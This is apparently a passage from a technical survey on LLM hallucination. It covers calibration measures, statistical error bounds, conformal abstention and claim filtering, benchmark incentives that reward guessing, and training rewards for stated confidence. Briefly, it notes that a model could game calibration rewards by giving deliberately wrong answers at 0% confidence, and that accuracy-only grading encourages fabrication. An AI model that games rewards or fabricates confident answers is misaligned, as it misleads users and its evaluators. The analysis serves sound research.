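The 1,000 answers have a BAS of 0.58. If the system reported 0.9999 instead of 0.95 on its 600 most confident answers, their order wouldn't change, so AURC would stay at 0.076. ECE would rise only from 0.03 to 0.06, but BAS would fall to 0.42.

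Wu and colleagues found a real case of this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

The two models score almost identically on the older measures. Their BAS differs because Llama gave a confidence close to 1 on more of its wrong answers.

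All twelve models tested had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, which is worse than the 0 a system would score by never answering. Someone who relied on their stated confidence would therefore have done worse, averaged over all thresholds, than someone who ignored the models. All twelve had a positive BAS on multiple-choice medical questions. The models included GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results may not describe the leading models of late 2026.

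Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer with one probability, raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Isotonic regression on 1,000 labelled answers raised it to 0.02 and cut ECE from 68% to 1.5%. Answering was then no longer harmful, but it was barely better than never answering. This is partly because Llama's confidence scores ranked its answers only slightly better than chance, with an AURC of 0.75 compared with about 0.81 for a random ranking, so few questions could be identified as worth the risk of answering.

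BAS also adds less than the table suggests. In these tests it closely tracked log loss, an older measure that also penalises confident errors heavily. The two differ when a model is underconfident. For example, if a model gives one right answer and one wrong one, log loss is the same whether both have a confidence of 0.999 or both have 0.001, but BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about 0 in the second. A builder who already reports log loss and whose model is mainly overconfident will learn little from adding BAS.

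### Why a threshold can miss its target

Suppose the builder wants at most 5% of delivered answers to be fabricated and chooses a threshold of 0.95 because 30 of the 600 answers accepted at that threshold were fabricated. Another 600 answers to similar questions could contain a different number of fabrications, and the long-run rate could be above 5%.

The *Clopper-Pearson bound* limits how far above. It is the rate *u* at which a sample of 600 would contain 30 or fewer fabrications only 5% of the time:

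Σ C(600, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)⁶⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to 30,

where C(600, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of 600. The solution is about 6.7%. The builder can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 6.7%, but not that it is at most 5%. With 20 fabrications among the 600, the bound would be 4.8%, and the 5% claim would hold.

#### Trying several thresholds

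The bound assumes the builder fixed the threshold before seeing the labels. In practice, builders try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage that still meets the target. This favours thresholds that happened to let through few fabrications in the sample.

The usual correction relies on the *union bound*, the fact that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances. A builder who tries 20 thresholds and wants 95% confidence overall therefore allows each one a 0.25% chance of a misleading bound instead of 5%. For 30 fabrications in 600, this raises the limit from 6.7% to 8.0%, or to 7.2% with three thresholds.

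The builder can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on half of the labels and computing the bound on the other half. If the second half contained 15 fabrications among 300 accepted answers, the bound would be 7.6%. This is tighter than the bound corrected for 20 thresholds, but looser than the one corrected for three.

### Misquoted Islamic texts

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applies this procedure to misquotations of the Qur'an and of hadiths, which are reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. The study builds on a competition described in *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025). Systems in that competition must label every passage and cannot abstain.

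Rushdi and colleagues combined publicly released model outputs with their own runs of models from other families, giving seven outputs per passage. They scored disagreement as the fraction of the seven that differed from the majority label. The system gives the majority label when disagreement is low and abstains when it is high. They chose the cutoff on a 60/40 calibration split, using a Clopper-Pearson bound with the union-bound correction. Seven outputs can produce only a few different scores, so there are few useful cutoffs and the correction can be small.

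When the system abstained on 14% of passages, its accuracy on the rest exceeded the best score on the competition's leaderboard. At 44% abstention, accuracy reached 94%. Out of 100 passages, that means about 53 correct labels, 3 wrong ones and 44 left for a person to check. The bound certified cutoffs in this region, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower than 94% because an upper limit on the error rate has to be above the rate observed in the same sample.

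The leaderboard comparison is weaker because the competition's test labels aren't public. Rushdi and colleagues therefore measured their system on the development set and used the leaderboard scores only as reference lines. A system that may skip the hardest passages also has an easier task than one that must label every passage.

These labels come closer than most to measuring grounding, because a quotation either matches the religious text or doesn't. But disagreement among the seven outputs can't reveal an error they all share, so these shared errors set a minimum error rate that no cutoff can lower.

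### Conformal methods

A Clopper-Pearson bound estimates how high the error rate might be at a given threshold. *Conformal* methods instead start from an acceptable error rate, α, which the builder chooses, and compute a threshold that meets it on average. They work with any score, but the system will withhold more answers if the score is poor.

The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new question in with the calibration questions would make no statistical difference. This holds if all the questions are drawn at random from the same pool, but fails if the calibration questions come from an old benchmark and the new ones from customers.

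#### Withholding whole answers

Conformal abstention applies this to complete answers. Researchers adapted it to language models in 2024, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) is a recent variant. In the simplest version, the builder computes the following for each threshold:

(number of calibration questions that receive a bad answer + 1) / (*n* + 1).

The added 1 allows for the chance that the next answer is bad. The builder then chooses the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α. For the 1,000 answers, the result is 3.1% at a threshold of 0.95, 8.1% at 0.80 and 20.1% at 0.50, so a builder with a target of 10% chooses 0.80.

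This guarantee covers the share of all questions that receive a bad answer, whereas selective risk is the share of answered questions that do. The difference grows as the system abstains more. With enough calibration data, a system that answered only 8% of questions and got half of those wrong would meet a 5% target, because only 4% of all questions would receive a bad answer. The meaning of "error at most 5%" therefore depends on whether the total includes abstentions.

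#### Removing claims from an answer

Withholding a long answer wastes the good claims in it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, label each claim as supported or not, and give it a confidence score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all of its unsupported claims.
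3. Sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Split each new answer into claims, delete those that score below this threshold, and join the rest into a new text.

Suppose that in the earlier answer about Japanese ambulances, the correct emergency number scores 0.95, the invented fee 0.70 and the invented survey 0.40. The lowest safe threshold for this answer is just above 0.70.

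To prove this, suppose there are 99 calibration answers and α is 10%, so the method takes the 90th-lowest threshold. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the answers are exchangeable, that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. In that case, the filter removes every unsupported claim.

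The guarantee is strict in that a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. It also requires a minimum number of labelled answers. For a 99% target the minimum is 99, and with fewer the method can only delete every claim.

It is weaker than a Clopper-Pearson bound in another respect, because the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and a builder has only one, which may be unrepresentative. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half at random, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of fully supported answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation is noise from testing on only 25 answers, but a calibration set of 25 is also too small for anyone to rely on a stated 90%.

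*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on who or what judges whether a claim is supported. If a lenient judge labels the calibration claims, the filter will let through claims that a stricter reader would reject.

### What filtering removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. They checked the claims themselves using Google and counted unverifiable claims as failures, so their labels come close to measuring whether a claim is grounded.

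Before filtering, only about a quarter of the biographies had no unsupported claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised this share to around 80%. On search queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised it from 78% to 93%. One original biography described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a member of the National Liberal Party and a historian of medieval Moldavia and Wallachia. The filtered version gave only his dates and described him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, which is still useful to someone who has never heard of him.

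Filtering removed more from medical answers. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. The model replied with the recommended age, the number of doses and the interval between them. Meeting a 90% target required deleting nearly all of this reply. Across their medical question sets, filtering with the same kind of frequency score kept an average of 24% of claims at this target, while filtering with a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

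Standard measures can hide this loss because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 40 of 100 answers and leaves an error in 10 of the other 60. Measured factuality would be 90%, although only 83% of the non-empty answers would be free of errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore report the share of non-empty answers and their factuality separately. They also check whether an answer that originally contained enough correct information still does after filtering.

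### An average over questions

Even if the assumptions hold, conformal guarantees describe an average over all questions, and the error rate on a particular subject may be much higher. In the calibration example, a threshold of 0.95 gives an error rate of 5% overall but 50% on the rare subject. Cherian and colleagues found the same problem in real answers. After ordinary conformal filtering, answers were much less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably underrepresented in the model's training data.

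Earlier theory shows that, without strong assumptions about the data, no useful method can provide a guarantee for every individual question. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee the error rate within each group on a list, such as medical specialties or sources of questions. They fit a threshold that depends on a question's groups, using quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the safe thresholds rather than their average. If the groups don't overlap, the builder can get a similar guarantee by calibrating each group separately.

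In the example, a separate threshold for the rare subject would withhold its 50 answers. Coverage would fall from 60% to 55%, and the error rate among the remaining 550 answers would be 0.9%. Separate thresholds protect only the groups that the builder listed, and each group needs enough labelled answers of its own.

Group guarantees tend to make filtering harsher, because the threshold has to rise for the difficult groups. Cherian and colleagues reduce this effect by choosing the promised probability for each question so that the answer keeps about 70% of its claims. For the shingles question, the promised probability fell from 90% to 63%, and the filter kept nearly the whole answer. On the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates.

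This turns a limit on error back into a calibrated confidence score. A reader who learns that an answer about a vaccine has a 63% chance of being error-free knows something useful, but still has to decide whether to act on it. A system that must keep errors below 10% can't show that answer.

### When the questions or the model change

Several studies have tested what happens when exchangeability fails. Chen and colleagues gave models a reference text with each question, then filtered the answers. In one test, they set the threshold using 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled examples, which GPT-4 had written, and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on maths problems. Some scoring methods kept factuality on target with Qwen3-4B, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with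 other models.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, keeping a false claim only if a model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. When a quarter of the claims in the test answers were replacements, calibrating on answers with 10% replacements left factuality far below the target. Calibrating on answers with the same share of replacements as the test set restored the guarantee, but many more answers came out empty. Such convincing errors may be rarer in ordinary use, but the result shows that recalibration can restore the promised error rate without making the score better at finding false claims.

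The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Operators often change both. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests run with the same settings as calibration substantially overstated how reliable the system would be after a change. The result hasn't been shown for large commercial models, but their providers can change such settings without telling the builder.

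*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds on held-out answers but claims no conformal guarantee for the resulting selective risk, because the data distribution may shift.

A builder who publishes an error limit should label a new random sample of delivered answers whenever the questions, the model or its settings change. Since the threshold is already fixed, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to that sample without the union-bound correction. Coverage, the share of questions whose answers are accepted, can give an earlier warning and needs no labels. If a threshold accepted 60% of the calibration questions but accepts 80% of this week's, something has changed. Steady coverage is less informative because the error rate can rise without affecting it.

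## Why models guess, and how scoring and training can reward abstention

A threshold can stop a fabricated answer from reaching the user, but the model has still written it. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to fabrication even when the training text contains no errors, and that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the main theorems and adds experiments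 on scoring.

### Writing a valid statement and recognising one

The theory compares writing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that would do badly at judging validity must also make errors when it writes statements.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. The training data contains only valid texts. The base model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.

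The recognition task is called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this task by labelling a text valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, then for any base model

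err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Errors labelled valid.** Each such text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the examples, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
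- **Valid texts labelled errors.** Suppose these texts make up a share *m* of the training distribution, which adds *m*/2 to err_iiv. The model must also give texts below the threshold a total probability of *m*, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

A model asked for a birthday it never saw in training has one right date and 364 wrong ones to choose from, leaving out "I don't know" for the moment. With no information, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is therefore wrong only about the valid half, which makes err_iiv ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

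#### Why a calibrated base model fabricates

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, so the theorem has to allow for it, which it does through δ. "I don't know" appears only occasionally in the training text, so a model that writes nothing else has a large δ, which removes the lower bound on its error rate.

If δ isn't zero, the model could predict its training text better by multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by some factor and rescaling the rest to match. Pretraining should therefore give a small δ to any model flexible enough to make this adjustment. Such a model gives a birthday about as often as the training text does, including for people whose birthdays it never saw. Kalai and Vempala had proved a special case of this, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

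"Calibrated" in that title describes how often the model writes certain texts, not whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. A finished assistant can decline every birthday it doesn't know, which gives it a large δ, and still be right on 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8. The theorem therefore doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never makes anything up.

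### Facts that appear once

The general theorem doesn't give the size of the error rate. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question no other example answers.

Suppose ten training examples give birthdays. Eight are about Einstein, and the other two come from obituaries of two different people. The singleton rate, which is the share of examples about people who appear only once, is 20%. Alan Turing's estimator takes this rate as roughly the chance that the next birthday from the same source will belong to someone the model has never seen. The model may well remember the two birthdays from the obituaries, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will get them wrong.

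The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. For each question, the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. If *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the singleton rate and *K* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

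Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong, but this is accurate only for very large *N*. With δ = 0, the formula gives 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be improved much.

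#### What the theory leaves out

The theorem assumes that users ask about the same things that the training text discusses, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues call a similar assumption in their general theorem unrealistic, although they expect more errors when it doesn't hold. Real facts also have patterns that random answers lack. For example, a surname may suggest a nationality, so a model can sometimes do better than chance on a person who doesn't appear in its training text.

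The singleton theory doesn't explain invented references well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate, but something else must cause those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

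They class such cases as "poor models". An older kind of language model predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of" both times, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A more recent example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one.

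According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the link between singleton rate, calibration and fabrication. But even a complete theory of base models wouldn't explain why fabrications survive post-training, when developers try to remove them.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 1% chance earns 0.01. Abstaining earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing.

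Penalizing errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a *confidence target*, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points per error, the same penalty Wu and colleagues use. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so the 60% guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
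|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 version gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula and the 2026 version give 3.)

Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for years, but language-model benchmarks rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but it gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6.

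Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports calibration error, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model could fabricate a wrong answer to every question and still have zero calibration error by stating 0% confidence each time.

The effect on rankings can be large. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to guess if unsure because only correct answers earn credit.

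| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It then answers about 62 more questions in every 100, which adds about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Roughly nine in ten of its abstentions therefore avoid a wrong answer, but an accuracy leaderboard would rank it lower for abstaining.

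These results show that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of today's fabrication it causes, because the study didn't compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained for a penalised score. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing if the test doesn't penalise errors.

### Reading the AA-Omniscience leaderboard

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a live leaderboard that penalises errors. Its questions test factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it. The main measure, the *net score*, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

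The leaderboard also lists a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the responses that weren't correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate therefore measures what a model does with questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting had the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 10. Its hallucination rate was about 22/32, or 69%, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

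Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. The table compares the two models, with unpublished figures calculated from the published ones.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Partial or declined | about 10 | about 37 |
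| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | about 24% | about 7% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the net score) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable is ahead by nine points on accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it is behind by eight, and with a penalty of 3 it would barely beat a model that declined every question. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer Fable because it gives more correct answers.

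Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but the share of its answers that were wrong also depends on its accuracy. If Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, it answered about 2% incorrectly, so about 4% of its answers were wrong. If it answered only 10% correctly, it answered 3.6% incorrectly, so about 26% of its answers were wrong, slightly more than Fable's share. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy was probably no higher than about 48%.

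The hallucination rate can also make an accurate model look bad. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 95 right would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it didn't decline the five it got wrong. Accuracy and net score are therefore better to look at first, with the hallucination rate then used to see how a model handles the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Scores also aren't comparable with those from the first version of the test, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most models' scores fell.

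### Telling the model what an error costs

A penalty applied only after the test can change which model ranks first, but it can't affect how the models answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high. Without a stated penalty, developers would have to agree on one level of caution, and no single level is right for every use.

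They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, they compared the model's ordinary answer with the result of a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question without and then with the safeguard.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
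|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who watches only that number would leave it out. A penalty of 1 reverses the result, even when the model isn't told about it, so most of the change in what developers would choose comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rule also improved all four models' scores without the safeguard, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

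Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard raises scores under an open rubric with no penalty, but only by one or two points. In that version, they told the model never to abstain and to pick the better of its two answers, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. In RiskEval, a test from January 2026, models expressed uncertainty but did not abstain more as the penalties rose.

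Stated penalties are also artificial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A builder who knows how harmful errors are could put the penalty in the system's standing instructions, but the results above suggest that they would need to test how the model responds.

#### Adding a reward for "I don't know"

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a fuller prompt that works on any model without further training. The prompt asks for a confidence score with each answer and announces a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs appear only in the prompt, and the model never actually receives them.

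If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*). This exceeds 0.4 only when *p* is above 0.7, so the prompt implicitly sets a confidence target of 70%.

Zong and colleagues also checked whether models abstained on the questions they would have answered wrongly. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it again and required a best guess. They then counted how many of its wrong answers abstaining had prevented and how many right answers it had still given. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and the answers were labeled for correctness.

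| GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Wrong answers caught | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% |

Per 100 questions, the I-CALM prompt removed about 32 wrong answers but also removed 9 right ones. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty led to fewer errors but removed more than half of the right answers. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions and declined the rest.

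On GPT-5 mini, an ordinary threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, though I-CALM's stated confidence was better calibrated. I-CALM did better than the threshold on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. A builder who already collects confidence scores should compare the two methods before switching to I-CALM, since a threshold is easier to adjust.

Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question with the I-CALM prompt. Its plain answers would have earned about −0.05, and declining every question would have earned 0.40. The prompt made the model much more cautious but, as in the open-rubric tests, not cautious enough for the stated rules.

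Zong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see what each one did. The payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking for a confidence score kept the model from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles helped it abstain when its answer was likely to be wrong.

### What post-training does to calibration

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. The rewards used in post-training can change how its confidence relates to its accuracy, for better or worse.

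Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these match their chances of being right. If the model samples from these probabilities, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the first answer's token probability toward 100%, so that probability no longer reflects the answer's 40% chance of being wrong.

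OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this explanation. The base model was well calibrated but became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that calibration worsened after chat training in all six open models they compared. Both results concern the probabilities of answer options, so they don't show how training affects the confidence a model states in words.

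#### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, give an answer and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The first part rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty for misstated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1. In general, the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability *p*, and it then equals *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the reward also encourages the model to give the answer most likely to be right.

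Without that second property, the reward could favor deliberately wrong answers, since a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this scores 0, less than any honest attempt. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, the honest 60% answer would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

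Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference, so the labels show whether an answer was correct, not whether the attached documents supported it. They tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other sets of general knowledge, science and maths questions.

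| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while lowering accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, which used maths problems for training, it cut calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10.

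Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their results are mixed. The right-or-wrong reward reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and increased it on the other sets. The improvement on HotpotQA came from higher accuracy rather than more sensible confidence. The trained model was 63% accurate there, and its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its results on the other sets fit the same pattern, but there accuracy hardly changed and confidence became more extreme.

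That model was also never trained to state a confidence, so the comparison exaggerates RLCR's advantage. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison because it was trained on labelled answers. On HotpotQA it comes close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. RLCR's AUROC advantage is larger on new subjects, at 0.68 against 0.58, and it doesn't require running a second large model. However, its ECE of 0.21 on those subjects is still too high for a builder to set a threshold without new calibration labels.

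RLCR doesn't train a model to abstain. Answering with honest confidence *p* earns an expected reward of *p*², which is never less than the zero earned by abstaining. RLCR leaves the decision to withhold an answer to a confidence threshold, so one trained model can serve a clinic and a quiz app with different thresholds. A model trained with a fixed penalty for errors would learn one level of caution for both.

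## Fabrications that carry high confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated score lets some bad answers past the threshold. As in the rare-subject example, these confident fabrications are most dangerous when they cluster in one subject or around one way of asking questions.

Researchers have found several causes of such clusters, and each distorts different confidence scores. Most of these studies label answers by whether they match a reference answer. Only the study of legal citations below checks answers against a source text.

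### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model normally gets right. They asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and kept those the model answered correctly every time. They then asked these questions in a new prompt with only one worked example. One version opened with a child asking for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a hard test.

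The researchers measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. The tests covered versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, made its errors with at least as much certainty as a 9-billion-parameter version.

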